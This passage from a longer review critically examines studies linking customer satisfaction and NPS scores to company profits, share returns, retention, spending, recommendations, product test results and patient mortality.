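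The evidence conflicts on whether a company's profits rise after its satisfaction score rises. Ittner, Larcker and Taylor (2009), in *The Stock Market's Pricing of Customer Satisfaction*, found that ACSI scores provide some extra information about future operating income. Jacobson and Mizik (2009), in *Customer Satisfaction-Based Mispricing*, object that this analysis did not remove fixed differences between companies. When they removed those differences in their own data, past changes in satisfaction did not significantly predict changes in return on assets, a standard measure of profitability. The findings could both be right, because a well-run company may have high scores and high profits every year. In that case, the score helps to identify profitable companies, but a rise in the score doesn't mean that profits are about to rise.

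Measurement error could also hide a real effect. Jacobson and Mizik think changes in the ACSI are mostly too noisy to add any information beyond what is in a company's accounts. The ACSI's own margins of error support this view. They imply a margin of about 3 points on the change between two scores, and many companies' scores move less than that in a year.

### Share portfolios chosen by satisfaction

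According to the efficient market hypothesis, share prices already reflect all public information. If investors know that a company's satisfied customers are valuable, its shares will already be expensive, and anyone who buys them should earn only an ordinary return. A portfolio of such companies can beat the market only if other investors underrate satisfaction. Satisfaction could therefore be very valuable even if the portfolio merely matched the market.

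Fornell and colleagues first checked whether share prices moved when ACSI published new scores. Across 161 announcements about 89 companies, prices rose by 0.34% more than expected after good news and fell by 0.17% more than expected after bad news. Neither movement was statistically significant. Ittner and colleagues did find that prices reacted quickly, but only to large increases in satisfaction.

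If investors mostly ignore the scores, someone who trades on them might profit. Fornell and his co-authors tested this with two hypothetical portfolios and a real investment fund.

| Portfolio | Period | Return | Market index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical, US | February 1997 to May 2003 | 40% | S&P 500: 13% |
| Real fund, US | April 2000 to December 2004 | 75% | S&P 500: −19% |
| Same fund, longer period | April 2000 to June 2014 | 518% | S&P 500: 31% |
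| Hypothetical, UK | August 2007 to April 2011 | 59% | FTSE 100: −6% |

The first hypothetical portfolio bought shares in companies whose ACSI scores were in the top 20% relative to their competitors and above the national average, then held them for at least a year. The companies in the bottom 80% returned about 20%, half as much as the portfolio. But the researchers chose this rule after the period was over, when it is fairly easy to find one that would have worked.

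The real fund avoids this problem, and an outside accounting firm audited its returns. The fund mainly bought shares in companies with high and rising scores, and made smaller bets against companies with low and falling scores. It beat the S&P 500 in 14 of 15 years. The exception was 2013, when it gained 21% and the index gained 30%.

The gap between 518% and 31% somewhat overstates the fund's advantage, because the fund reinvested its dividends while the 31% figure for the index excludes them. If the index had paid dividends of about 2% a year, its total return would have been a little over 70%, still far below the fund's.

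A fund can also earn more by taking more risk. Researchers adjust for this by estimating the fund's alpha, which is the return left after accounting for its exposure to the market and other known influences, such as the size of the companies it owns. Fornell and colleagues estimated an alpha of 0.9% a month, or 10.8% a year. It fell to 8.4% a year when they also adjusted for the tendency of profitable companies to have higher returns. They expected this fall because, in their theory, satisfaction affects share prices partly through profits.

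They also tested whether satisfied customers led to higher profits than analysts had forecast. Profits fell short of forecasts in 37% of quarters for companies the fund had bought, and in 49% for companies it had bet against. The per-share amounts are much weaker evidence. Profits beat forecasts by an average of 3.3 cents a share for companies the fund had bought and 0.9 cents for those it had bet against, but results varied so widely that chance could easily explain the difference.

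The audit confirms that the fund earned these returns, but not that satisfaction was the reason. The fund's managers followed no fixed formula, so nobody else can reproduce their decisions exactly. Until early 2003 they also made some trades before ACSI published the scores. This probably had little effect on returns, since prices barely moved on publication, but an outside investor could not have made those trades on the same information. Fornell founded the ACSI and owned the fund, so he had an interest in the result.

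One of the fund's early rules was to look for companies whose satisfaction scores had risen by at least two points. Many increases of that size would have been sampling error, so the managers would have been choosing companies partly at random. That should have made it harder to beat the market, so the high returns probably came from the level of satisfaction or from something else about the companies they chose.

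The UK test used explicit rules to split 74 companies into two halves by satisfaction. Over four years, the top half returned 59% and the bottom half 13%, and both comfortably beat the FTSE 100. Since even the bottom half beat the index, part of the success must come from the choice of companies or from investing equally in each. Comparing the two halves with each other is therefore fairer than comparing either with the index, and the top half still did much better. However, four years is a short period, especially when it includes a financial crisis.

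### The dispute over the excess returns

Jacobson and Mizik argued in *The Financial Markets and Customer Satisfaction* (2009) that the apparent success of satisfaction portfolios came from a few technology companies. They matched ACSI scores with share returns for 104 companies from 1996 to 2006. Their top portfolio held companies whose scores were above the national average and rising. It beat its expected return by 0.53% a month, a difference that was just short of statistical significance by the usual standard.

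They then split the companies into three groups: computer and Internet companies, utilities, and all others. The ten computer and Internet companies, including Apple, Amazon, Dell and eBay, supplied only 8% of the observations. The top portfolio beat its expected return by 2.7% a month in this group, 0.17% among utilities and 0.45% among the others. Only the 2.7% result was statistically significant.

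Jacobson and Mizik also questioned the usual adjustment for risk. A satisfaction portfolio changes as scores change, and only about 30% of the companies in the top portfolio at the end of the study would have been in it at the start. Its riskiness therefore probably changed too, but the standard method assumes that it stayed constant. When Jacobson and Mizik let risk vary over time, none of the excess returns was significant at the 5% level. Outside technology and utilities, companies with below-average but rising scores had higher estimated returns than companies with above-average and rising scores. This counts against the idea that satisfaction leaders make the best investments, although the difference could be due to chance.

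Fornell, Mithas and Morgeson replied in *The Economic and Statistical Significance of Stock Returns on Customer Satisfaction* (2009) that 0.53% a month is 6.4% a year. Even without the technology companies and utilities, the excess return was 5.4% a year, which they said would beat 99% of actively managed stock funds. They attributed the lack of statistical significance to a test too weak to detect real effects.

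They were right that the test was weak, but a weak test doesn't show that the returns were real. From the published figures, the 95% confidence interval around the 5.4% estimate is roughly −2% to 13% a year, so the data are compatible with no excess return and with one as large as the fund's 10.8%. When risk is allowed to vary over time, the estimate for the same companies falls to about 2.5% a year, with a range of about −7% to 12%. Jacobson and Mizik showed that the evidence for a general effect was poor, but they did not rule one out.

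Jacobson and Mizik's rejoinder also identified a mistake in the reply. Fornell and his co-authors had cited a simulation by Kothari and Warner (2001) as evidence that tests of this kind miss an excess return of 3% a year almost 70% of the time. According to Jacobson and Mizik, the simulated tests had detected it 69% of the time. They also objected that the reply still assumed constant risk and left out about a quarter of the available data, from the early years of the ACSI.

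The fund's later returns are better evidence than either side had in 2009. The published figures imply that it gained about 250% between the end of 2004 and mid-2014, while the S&P 500 gained about 60% before dividends. These returns came after the period the 2006 paper covered, so they can't result from fitting a strategy to old data. Luck alone is also unlikely to explain them.

However, they don't settle whether the effect is general. Fornell and colleagues compared the fund with the technology-heavy NASDAQ index and still found an alpha of 11.2%. The fund therefore did better than technology shares as a whole, but a few highly successful technology companies could have produced much of its return. A better test would be to publish the fund's results without those companies, or to have an independent group announce a fixed trading rule and follow it for several years.

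### The average across 96 studies

Otto, Szymanski and Varadarajan (2019), in *Customer satisfaction and firm performance*, combined 251 correlations from 96 studies, 29 of them unpublished. The average correlation was 0.101, with a 95% interval from 0.075 to 0.127. Individual correlations ranged from −0.59 to 0.99; 192 were positive, but only half of those were statistically significant, and 55 were negative.

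The average correlation between satisfaction and revenue was 0.092, much lower than the 0.35 that MeasuringU found between NPS and growth. This suggests that the NPS figure may be too high, although the two analyses did not measure exactly the same thing.

| Type of study | Correlations | Average | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 96 | 0.144 | 0.092 to 0.196 |
| Goods | 48 | 0.049 | 0.016 to 0.083 |
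| Single question | 55 | 0.156 | 0.100 to 0.213 |
| ACSI-type index | 107 | 0.108 | 0.073 to 0.144 |
| Other sets of questions | 89 | 0.061 | 0.015 to 0.107 |
| Top-box score | 33 | 0.181 | 0.102 to 0.258 |
| Full scale | 218 | 0.092 | 0.065 to 0.119 |
| Profit | 97 | 0.127 | 0.091 to 0.165 |
| Share price | 34 | 0.113 | 0.072 to 0.153 |
| Revenue | 97 | 0.092 | 0.045 to 0.139 |
| Market share | 23 | −0.019 | −0.105 to 0.068 |

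Single questions did at least as well as more elaborate indices, but the differences were not statistically significant. When Otto and colleagues adjusted for other features of the studies, the ACSI-type indices did slightly better, but again the difference was not significant.

The evidence is stronger for top-box scores, which count only the customers who choose the highest one or two ratings. Their advantage over the full scale was not significant in the simple comparison but became significant after the adjustment. This may be because most customers say they are satisfied, so the useful distinction is between satisfied and delighted customers. Services had a clear advantage over goods in the simple comparison, but it was no longer significant after the adjustment.

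Otto and colleagues predicted a correlation of 0.349 under the most favourable combination of conditions: a business outside retail, a top-box score, satisfaction with a single transaction and share price as the outcome. They call this correlation reasonably strong, but they picked the best option for each feature after seeing the results, and two of the four choices rested on differences that were only marginally significant.

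Only 27 of the 251 correlations compared an outcome with satisfaction from an earlier period. The rest mostly show that satisfaction and good performance occur together, which is weaker than showing that satisfaction predicts later performance. The correlations using earlier satisfaction scores were not significantly stronger or weaker than the others, but with so few of them, the comparison is rough.

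Otto and colleagues also modelled what might cause both satisfaction and profit. Advertising had a direct association of 0.178 with profit, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship, and an indirect association through satisfaction of only about 0.013. If the model is right, advertising raises profit mostly in ways that don't involve satisfaction, and it also accounts for some of the correlation between satisfaction and profit.

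### Why market share is different

Satisfaction has no average correlation with market share. People presumably buy more from companies they like, but a company that grows often has to serve customers whose tastes its product fits less well. If a company has a million customers with an average satisfaction of 80 and gains 250,000 more with an average of 70, its overall score falls to 78, even though none of the original customers is less happy.

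Otto and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Larger companies tended to have less satisfied customers and larger market shares. After adjusting for company size, advertising and several other factors, the researchers found a small positive relationship of 0.041 between satisfaction and market share. A company that judges its managers on both measures may therefore be setting goals that are hard to achieve together.

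### Forecasting a single company

A correlation of 0.101 can be real and still be nearly useless for forecasting how one company will do, because it accounts for about 1% of the variation in performance. If two companies are picked at random, the one with the higher satisfaction score will perform better about 53% of the time, compared with 61% for MeasuringU's NPS correlation.

Suppose companies' profits grow by 5% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A forecaster who doesn't know a company's satisfaction score could say with 95% confidence that its profit growth will be between about −15% and 25%. If the score is one standard deviation above average, the forecast rises from 5% to 6%, and the range becomes about −14% to 26%. Across a thousand companies with that score, the margin of error on their average growth would be only about 0.6 points, so the one-point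 advantage would be easy to see.

A company can easily perform badly despite a high satisfaction score. The computer maker Gateway joined the hypothetical US portfolio in August 2000, when its ACSI score of 78 was among the best in its industry. Demand for personal computers then fell sharply, and within a year Gateway's shares had lost 84% of their value.

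## Studies that follow individual customers

A company's profits depend on costs, rivals and luck as well as on its customers, so a weak correlation between satisfaction and profit may hide a stronger effect on what customers do. Researchers can look for that effect by asking people to rate a company and then checking whether the same people stayed, spent more or recommended it. People who give higher ratings are more likely to do each of these, but the relationship is mostly weak. It almost disappears when researchers compare changes in a person's rating with changes in how that person divides spending between brands.

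### Why people and companies can give different results

A single rating is a noisy measure of what a customer thinks, and averaging removes much of the noise. Suppose customers give one company 8 out of 10 on average and another company 7, with a standard deviation of 2 for each. A randomly chosen customer of the first company will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen customer of the second only about 64% of the time. With ratings from 200 customers of each company, the first company will have the higher average almost every time.

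Averaging also helps explain why satisfaction and recommendation scores match more closely for companies than for individuals. *The predictive ability of different customer feedback metrics for retention* (de Haan, Verhoef and Wiesel, 2015) reports a correlation of only 0.39 between individual customers' answers to the two questions in a Dutch survey, while MeasuringU puts the correlation across industries at 0.97.

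The relationship between satisfaction and retention can reverse when we compare companies instead of individual customers. A discount supermarket may get lower ratings than an expensive one but keep more of its customers because they can't find lower prices elsewhere, even though the happier customers at each shop stay longer.

Comparing different customers may also be a poor way to predict what happens when one customer's satisfaction changes. A customer who gives everything a 9 may also hate switching banks. If a bad phone call lowers her rating to 7, she won't necessarily become as likely to leave as a customer who has always given 7s.

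### Satisfaction and staying

In the 1990s, before he proposed the NPS, Reichheld observed that many customers who left a company had said they were satisfied with it. He called satisfaction measurement a trap. But when most customers are satisfied, most of those who leave can be too, even if satisfaction has a large effect on loyalty. Suppose 90 of a company's 100 customers are satisfied, and 20% of them leave, compared with 60% of the 10 who are dissatisfied. The company loses 18 satisfied customers and 6 dissatisfied ones. Three-quarters of those who left were satisfied, although a dissatisfied customer was three times as likely to leave. To learn whether satisfaction predicts leaving, researchers have to compare how often satisfied and dissatisfied customers leave.

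In *A Dynamic Model of the Duration of the Customer's Relationship*, Bolton (1998) used 22 months of data on mobile phone customers. The statistical model estimates the chance that a current customer will cancel at any given time, and how much satisfaction raises or lowers that chance. Small differences in the monthly cancellation rate add up. If 2% of customers cancel each month, 64% will remain after 22 months, compared with 72% if 1.5% cancel.

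Customers who gave higher ratings before deciding whether to cancel stayed longer. Bolton found that satisfaction explained about as much of the difference in length of stay as price did. But that comparison covers only the differences that Bolton's model could explain, so satisfaction and price together may not account for most cancellations.

The effect also depended on how long someone had been a customer. People who had been customers for many months gave more weight to their existing opinion of the company and less to the latest event. A new customer who has a bad first month has no earlier good experiences to offset it and may leave quickly. Bolton also found that customers responded strongly to losses from their dealings with the company, such as a service failure, and hardly at all to gains. A company could therefore lose customers over one bad incident that it could not have predicted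 from a routine survey taken a few months earlier.

De Haan and colleagues compared several measures across a much wider range of businesses. In 2010, 6,649 Dutch consumers rated 93 companies in 18 industries, including banks, airlines, supermarkets and online shops. Two years later, the researchers asked the same consumers whether they were still customers. They received answers for 1,375 of the original 8,924 ratings, and in 27% of these the customer had left.

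| Measure in 2010 | Correlation with staying | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|
| Length of time as a customer | 0.199 | 4.0% |
| Satisfaction of 6 or 7 out of 7 | 0.184 | 3.4% |
| NPS category | 0.170 | 2.9% |
| Recommendation answer, 0 to 10 | 0.159 | 2.5% |
| Satisfaction, 1 to 7 | 0.151 | 2.3% |
| Effort needed to get a request handled | −0.073 | 0.5% |

Even a correlation as small as 0.184 implies a difference that a manager would care about. About 82% of the customers who gave one of the top two satisfaction ratings stayed, compared with about 65% of the others. But about a third of the customers who left had also given one of the top two ratings. Reichheld was therefore right that a company can lose many customers who seem happy, but this doesn't justify his conclusion that satisfaction doesn't matter.

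In De Haan and colleagues' study, the top-two satisfaction rating and the NPS, which both group customers by extreme answers, did better than the full scales they came from. Otto and colleagues' meta-analysis also found an advantage for top-box scores. De Haan and colleagues could not tell which of the two measures was better. They calculated a 49.6% chance that the top-two rating was the best of all the measures they tested and a 49.1% chance that the NPS was.

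They also tested the measures on new data, fitting their models to two-thirds of the answers and testing them on the remaining third. A model with only the customer's age, sex, income and length of relationship could pick out a group, one-tenth of customers, that left at 1.4 times the average rate. Adding the top-two satisfaction rating raised this to 1.8 times, and adding the NPS instead raised it to 2.2 times. If 27% of customers left overall, about 60% of the group picked out by the NPS model would have left. That would be useful to a company deciding whom to call with a special offer. But a tenth of the test group was only about 46 people, so the difference between 1.8 and 2.2 is five or six people.

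The models were much worse at classifying all customers. The best one, which used the top-two satisfaction rating, correctly predicted whether a customer would stay or leave 65% of the time. Guessing that every customer would stay would have been right about 73% of the time, but it would not have identified any customers for the company to call.

In the Dutch data, a one-point difference between companies' average ratings predicted retention more strongly than a one-point difference between customers of the same company. The estimates imply that a customer with an average chance of staying, 73%, would have a chance of about 77% if she rated the company one point higher than its other customers did. If instead the company's average rating were one point higher than its competitors', her chance would be about 90%, even if her own rating were only average for that company. De Haan and colleagues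 explain this by the lack of alternatives, since an unhappy customer of the best company in an industry has no better company to switch to. Noise in individual ratings probably contributes too, because it makes the effect of a person's own opinion look smaller than it is. A full point is also a much bigger gap between two companies' averages than between two people's ratings. Industries with more satisfied customers did not keep significantly more of them.

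De Haan and colleagues tested five measures in each of 18 industries at the level of individual customers. Of the 90 tests, 36 found significant relationships, far more than the four or five expected by chance, so ratings predict retention in many of these industries. They also recommend different measures for different industries, for example the top-two satisfaction rating for banks and the NPS for holiday parks. The evidence for these recommendations is thin, because each industry had only 51 to 135 answers. With samples that small, chance may well determine which of several similar measures predicts best.

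Only 15% of the original ratings had a follow-up, and people who had given higher recommendation scores were slightly more likely to respond. The researchers adjusted for this and found no significant bias in their results. They also relied on people to report whether they were still customers, which is much harder to answer about a petrol station than about an insurance policy.

### What customers say they will do

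Mittal and Kamakura (2001) used commercial records, rather than people's memories, to find out which brand each of 100,040 car owners bought next. A carmaker had surveyed the owners in their 33rd month with a car, asking how satisfied they were with the manufacturer and how likely they were to buy from it again, both on five-point scales.

More satisfied owners were more likely to buy the same brand, but moving from "somewhat satisfied" to "very satisfied" affected what people bought much more than moving from "very dissatisfied" to "somewhat dissatisfied", which made little difference. Mittal and Kamakura calculated that an analyst who assumed every step on the scale had the same effect would underestimate the larger effect by 64%.

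Stated intentions followed the opposite pattern. In a model of how likely owners said they were to buy again, the four steps up the satisfaction scale added 0.77, 0.73, 0.59 and 0.26. The last step added the least to stated intentions, even though it added a great deal to actual repurchasing. A carmaker that relied on stated intentions would conclude that it could stop once customers were somewhat satisfied, and would miss the most valuable improvement.

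Owners who gave the same rating also differed in how likely they were to buy the brand again. Women were more likely than men to do so, and people over 60 were more likely than younger people. Owners with a degree were less likely to buy again than those whose education ended with high school, perhaps because graduates researched other cars more. Average ratings showed little of this. Women rated the company 4.28 on average and men 4.18, a gap that greatly understates the difference in loyalty.

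Mittal and Kamakura's most striking result concerns 3,815 single women who lived in suburbs and had no children at home. All of them bought the same brand again, whatever rating they had given, so satisfaction had no correlation with repurchase. Yet their satisfaction had a correlation of 0.61 with their stated intention to buy again, almost the same as the 0.64 among other owners. The researchers attribute this to bias in how the women answered surveys, but the women may have answered accurately and had other reasons for staying with the brand. If everyone in a group buys again, even accurate ratings can't predict who will. The researchers also chose this group after looking at charts of the same data, and a 100% repurchase rate that includes very dissatisfied owners is odd enough to need checking in another dataset.

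Satisfaction and intentions correlate partly because people answer survey questions about both within the same few minutes. Someone who is in a good mood or likes to give high marks will rate both highly. Mittal and Kamakura cite an experiment in which Mazursky and Geva (1989) found a high correlation between satisfaction and intentions when people answered both questions together. When the same people stated their intentions again two weeks later, the correlation with their original satisfaction had disappeared.

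This is a problem for studies that use intentions in place of behaviour. *Unlocking Sales Success* (Talbert, Honeycutt and Hodge, 2024) analysed interviews with 169 managers and executives at large companies about their suppliers. Promoters were the most likely to say they would renew a contract without inviting rival bids, and detractors the least likely. But the interviewers asked about renewal just after the recommendation score, and asked what the buyer would do "if you had the authority". The contracts were worth about $18 million on average over their lifetime, and executives who like a supplier may still have to put a contract of that size out to tender.

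### How customers divide their spending

Many customers use two or three supermarkets or several bank cards, so a company can lose most of their business while they still count as customers. Researchers therefore measure share of wallet, the percentage of a customer's spending in a category that goes to each brand.

Keiningham and several colleagues, whose Norwegian data had cast doubt on the NPS as a predictor of growth, also surveyed more than 8,000 American customers of banks, large retailers and internet providers twice, about a year apart. They recorded whether the customers had stayed, how they had divided their spending and whether they had recommended the company. Intention to recommend was only weakly related to changes in share of spending, and no single measure accounted for more than 20% of the variation in any outcome.

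Keiningham and colleagues concluded that companies should use several questions, because this improved predictions of retention by an average of nearly 20% in two of the three industries. MeasuringU points out that the improvement was very small in absolute terms, with the extra questions accounting for at most about 1.6 percentage points more of the variation. The two figures are compatible because the 20% is relative to the very small share of variation that a single question accounted for.

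In 2015 another team that included Keiningham asked why ratings predicted spending so poorly. Their project covered about 80,000 customers in 15 countries, but the main analysis used 1,138 Americans who answered again six months later. The researchers compared the change in each person's rating of a brand with the change in that brand's share of the person's spending.

| Change in | Correlation with change in share of spending | Variation accounted for |
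|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction rating | 0.066 | 0.4% |
| Intention to recommend | 0.065 | 0.4% |
| NPS category | 0.067 | 0.4% |
| Brand's rank by satisfaction | 0.285 | 8% |
| Rank, converted with a Zipf curve | 0.403 | 16% |

A brand's rank is its position among the brands a customer uses. Suppose someone rates one supermarket 8 and another 9. If the first improves and she raises her rating to 9, the two are tied and she still has no reason to prefer it. If she raises it to 10, it moves into first place and she may start doing her main weekly shop there. A shop can also lose her business without getting worse if a better one opens nearby.

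The Zipf curve accounts for first place being worth much more than second. In its simplest form, it gives the second-ranked brand half as much as the first and the third-ranked brand a third as much. With three supermarkets, the shares of a customer's spending would be about 55%, 27% and 18%. A shop would gain about 9 percentage points by moving from third to second and 27 by moving from second to first.

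Keiningham told the *Wall Street Journal* that when people change their scores, it "has almost no relationship to how they divide their spending". That fairly describes the 0.067 correlation, but it applies equally to satisfaction. MeasuringU objects that the researchers converted only satisfaction scores into ranks, not recommendation scores. Since the two had almost identical correlations before the conversion, ranked recommendation scores would probably have done about as well as ranked satisfaction scores. Keiningham also promotes the Wallet Allocation Rule, a rank-based method for companies.

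Even the 16% doesn't establish that a higher rank leads to more spending, because the researchers measured both changes over the same six months. For example, someone who moves house and switches supermarkets may come to like the new one best because she now knows it well.

Ratings look more useful when researchers compare different customers than when they compare the same customers over time. In a New Zealand study, Mecredy and colleagues matched the recommendation scores of 2,785 business customers to five years of purchase records. MeasuringU reports that promoters spent 13% more on average than passives and 46% more than detractors. But big customers may get better service, in which case their high spending would explain their high scores. The company studied was also close to a monopoly, so its detractors had few alternatives.

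### Intending to recommend and recommending

The NPS question is about recommendations, so it should predict them better than it predicts spending. In *Does the Net Promoter Score Predict Recommendations?*, Sauro and Lewis tested this with American users of eight online grocery services. They surveyed 390 people in December 2021 and January 2022, then contacted them again 30 to 60 days later and got 320 usable replies.

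In the follow-up, 58% of promoters said they had recommended the service in the previous month, compared with 14% of detractors. The correlation between NPS category and recommending was 0.35, about twice the correlation between NPS and retention in the Dutch data. The categories still matched people's behaviour only loosely. More than 40% of promoters had not recommended the service, and the published figures imply that nearly half of the passives had, although the NPS calculation scores passives as zero.

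Promoters also bought more. In the previous month, 95% of them had used the service again, compared with 79% of detractors, and by customers' own estimates, promoters had spent an average of $99 (57%) more. The correlation between NPS category and the amount spent was 0.24.

All of these figures depend on what people remembered and chose to report. Sauro and Lewis warn that people who like a brand may exaggerate how often they recommend it or buy from it, and suggest paying more attention to the gap between promoters and detractors than to the percentages. But exaggeration would also widen the gap, because promoters would exaggerate more than detractors. People may also want to seem consistent, which gives someone who said she would recommend a service a small reason to say later that she did.

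A recommendation earns a company money only if a friend acts on it and then brings in more than he costs. Kumar, Petersen and Leone (2007) tried to track all of these steps in *How Valuable Is Word of Mouth?*. Their samples were 9,900 customers of a telecommunications company and 6,700 of a financial firm, according to The Financial Brand's *The harsh truth about word of mouth referrals*. Far more customers said they would refer a friend than brought in a profitable one.

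Kumar and his co-authors calculated two values for each customer. Lifetime value is what the customer would spend over a set period at the current rate, minus the cost of marketing to that customer, according to the summary in CBS News' *How Valuable Is Word of Mouth?*. Referral value is the value of the business from people the customer refers, minus the marketing costs of prompting the referrals. A high lifetime value was a poor predictor of a high referral value, and the researchers concluded that the customers who buy most are probably not a company's best marketers.

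This undermines the idea that one number can stand for everything a loyal customer does. A company that wants to keep its biggest spenders and one that wants more referrals may need to look after different customers. However, The Financial Brand reports an objection from the analyst Ron Shevlin that neither formula subtracts the cost of the goods or services. A customer who pays $500 a year and costs $20 in marketing would count as worth $480, even if serving him cost $490. Some referrals that appear profitable may therefore have lost money.

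*It's all relative* (2014) cites Morgan and Rego's 2008 finding of a much higher correlation, above 0.90, between intending to recommend and recommending. However, Morgan and Rego used company averages, which would have removed much of the noise that keeps the correlation among individual grocery shoppers down to 0.35. A company with more customers who intend to recommend it probably gets more recommendations, even though it can't be sure which customers will make them. *It's all relative* also cites Kamakura and colleagues (2002), who found that bank customers' intentions to recommend helped to predict their share of spending, how long they stayed and how profitable they were.

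### Ratings compared with past behaviour

In the Dutch data, the length of time someone had been a customer had a correlation of 0.199 with staying, slightly higher than the 0.184 for the most predictive rating. The difference is too small to mean much in a sample of this size, but the company can look up how long every customer has been with it at almost no cost, while it gets ratings only from those who reply.

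Ratings also give some of the same information as past behaviour. The grocery shoppers who spent most after the survey may well have been spending most before it, and Sauro and Lewis report no adjustment for this. If a company already knows that a shopper spends $270 a month, her rating of 9 out of 10 may not much improve its forecast of what she will spend next month.

Ratings therefore add less to predictions when the company already knows more about its customers. De Haan and colleagues knew only how long each customer had been with the company and a few personal details, and ratings clearly improved their predictions. At Airbnb, the recommendation score added little once analysts accounted for other factors.

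Customers' written comments may be more informative than their scores. MeasuringU describes a study by Zaki and colleagues (2016) of about 3,000 customers of a large international company that sells equipment and services to other businesses. The comments customers left after choosing a score helped identify those at risk of leaving better than the NPS did alone.

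## Comparisons of ratings with measured quality

The marketing studies test whether ratings predict what the seller gains, but a buyer would rather know whether a highly rated product or service is actually better. Ratings could predict sales well without predicting quality, since people also go back to things that are worse than they realise. Testing the link with quality requires a measure that doesn't depend on the raters' opinions, and researchers have found usable ones for household products, medical care and university teaching. Higher ratings often go with higher quality, but the link is mostly weak, and in one of the best-designed studies it reversed when researchers looked at later results.

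### What users can and cannot judge

Someone who eats at a restaurant knows whether she liked the food. Economists call this an experience quality because people can judge it by using the product. Other qualities, which economists call credence qualities, stay hidden even after use, so the buyer has to take them on trust. For example, a patient whose cough clears up after a week of antibiotics can't tell whether it would have cleared up without them. Expert advice is often like this, because people ask for it when they don't know the answer themselves.

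Most things people rate have some qualities that raters can judge and others that they usually can't. TED describes a $300 child car seat that scored well below a $50 one in tests of crash protection and ease of use. Any parent can find out whether a seat is easy to use, but very few learn how it performs in a crash. Similarly, a patient can judge whether a doctor listened, and a chatbot's user can judge whether an answer was clear, without knowing whether the diagnosis or the answer was right.

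Some qualities become visible too late to affect the rating. The owner of a washing machine will eventually know how long it lasted, but the shop will probably ask her for a review before then.

### Product ratings and laboratory tests

De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein (2016), in *Navigating by the stars*, compared average Amazon user ratings with scores from Consumer Reports, a US organisation that tests products. They covered 1,272 products in 120 categories, including bike helmets, smoke alarms and blood pressure monitors. Buyers in these categories broadly agree on what makes one product better than another.

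De Langhe said in a CU Boulder press release (2016) that when one product has a higher user rating than another, there is only a 57% chance that it also did better in the tests. If both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, so user ratings would account for about 5% of the variation in test scores. The ratings also failed to predict resale prices, which are a useful second check because buyers of used goods have their own reasons to care about quality and don't depend on one organisation's choice of tests.

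Some of the mismatch is noise, because many products had too few ratings for a reliable average. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 stars, an average of 10 ratings has a margin of error of about 0.7 stars, which is larger than the gap between many competing products. With 200 ratings, the margin falls to about 0.2 stars.

The *Journal of Consumer Research* published several replies. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising, given some unresolved statistical issues, differences among consumers, and differences in how consumers use ratings. They also questioned whether the low correlation matters. Their point about differences among consumers is stronger for headphones than for smoke alarms, because people disagree about how music should sound but agree that an alarm should detect fires.

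Simonson (2016), in *Imperfect Progress*, replied that reviews often greatly improve consumers' ability to estimate quality, and that only a small minority of people consult Consumer Reports. For someone who would otherwise go by the packaging, a 57% chance of picking the better product may well be an improvement. But de Langhe and colleagues also objected that consumers relied on ratings far more than the ratings' match with test results could justify. Köcher and Köcher, in *Should We Reach for the Stars?*, later also found that ratings matched test results poorly.

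User ratings also tended to be higher for more expensive products. According to an early version of *Navigating by the Stars*, consumers believe a rating reflects value for money, meaning quality minus price. If it did, an expensive product would have to be much better than a cheap one to get the same rating.

### Patient satisfaction, spending and deaths

Medical care has many more qualities that users can't see than a bike helmet does. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012), the best-known study of patient satisfaction, used a national US survey of 51,946 adults. Four of its five satisfaction questions covered things patients can judge, asking how often doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. The fifth asked patients to rate their health care overall from 0 to 10.

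The researchers measured patients' satisfaction in the first year and their health spending in the second. After adjustment for health, income, insurance and earlier use of care, spending was 8.8% higher for the most satisfied quarter of patients than for the least satisfied quarter (95% confidence interval 1.6% to 16.6%). The most satisfied patients were also more likely to be admitted to hospital, though slightly less likely to visit an emergency department.

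Death records covered 36,428 of these people for an average of 3.9 years. At any given time, people in the most satisfied quarter were 26% more likely to die than otherwise similar people in the least satisfied quarter (hazard ratio 1.26, confidence interval 1.05 to 1.53). Since 3.8% of the group died, a 26% increase is roughly one extra death per hundred people over about four years.

Fenton and colleagues suggested that doctors may please patients by agreeing to requests for unnecessary tests and drugs, some of which do harm. Another possibility is that sicker patients rely on and appreciate their doctors more. The researchers doubted this because the satisfied patients reported better health, and because the hazard ratio rose to 1.44 when they excluded people who were in poor health and had several chronic diseases.

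In *Methodological Considerations When Studying the Association between Patient‐Reported Care Experiences and Mortality* (2014), Xu and colleagues reanalysed the same data, separating deaths that good medical care could have prevented from other deaths. They found a significant link with satisfaction for the other deaths and for all deaths together, but not for preventable deaths, where one would expect a clear link if satisfied patients were dying of bad care. This is evidence against Fenton's explanation, but it is not decisive, because splitting the deaths left fewer in each group and made a real effect harder to detect.

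Two other results from the reanalysis are harder to rebut. More than half of the respondents had moved to a different satisfaction quartile within a year, so a single survey was a poor guide to the care they received over the next four years. Of the five questions, only the one about time spent with the patient was significantly related to mortality, and doctors presumably spend more time with patients they are worried about.

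Fenton's team studied the question again in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample* (Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues, 2019), this time with 92,952 people and counting only deaths within the two years of the survey. The team added its adjustments in stages. Only about 1% of the people died, so the odds ratios below are almost the same as ratios of the chance of dying.

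| Adjusted for | Odds ratio for death, most against least satisfied quarter | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, income and similar background | 0.91 | 0.73 to 1.14 |
| Also how healthy people said they were | 1.57 | 1.25 to 1.98 |
| Also smoking, illnesses and use of care | 1.59 | 1.26 to 2.02 |

The link between satisfaction and death appeared only after adjusting for how healthy people said they were, and only among women. The adjustment is reasonable because healthy people may be happier with their doctors and also live longer. But it may create a false link if some people simply give generous ratings. For example, a cheerful woman with heart trouble might call her health "very good" and also rate her doctor highly. The adjustment compares her with people who really are in very good health. She is more likely to die than they are, so high satisfaction will appear to raise the risk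 of death.

Satisfaction, or the care that produces it, therefore probably doesn't cause deaths. However, if an individual patient's satisfaction were a good measure of how well her doctors were treating her, we would expect satisfied patients to be significantly less likely to die, and none of the three rows shows that.

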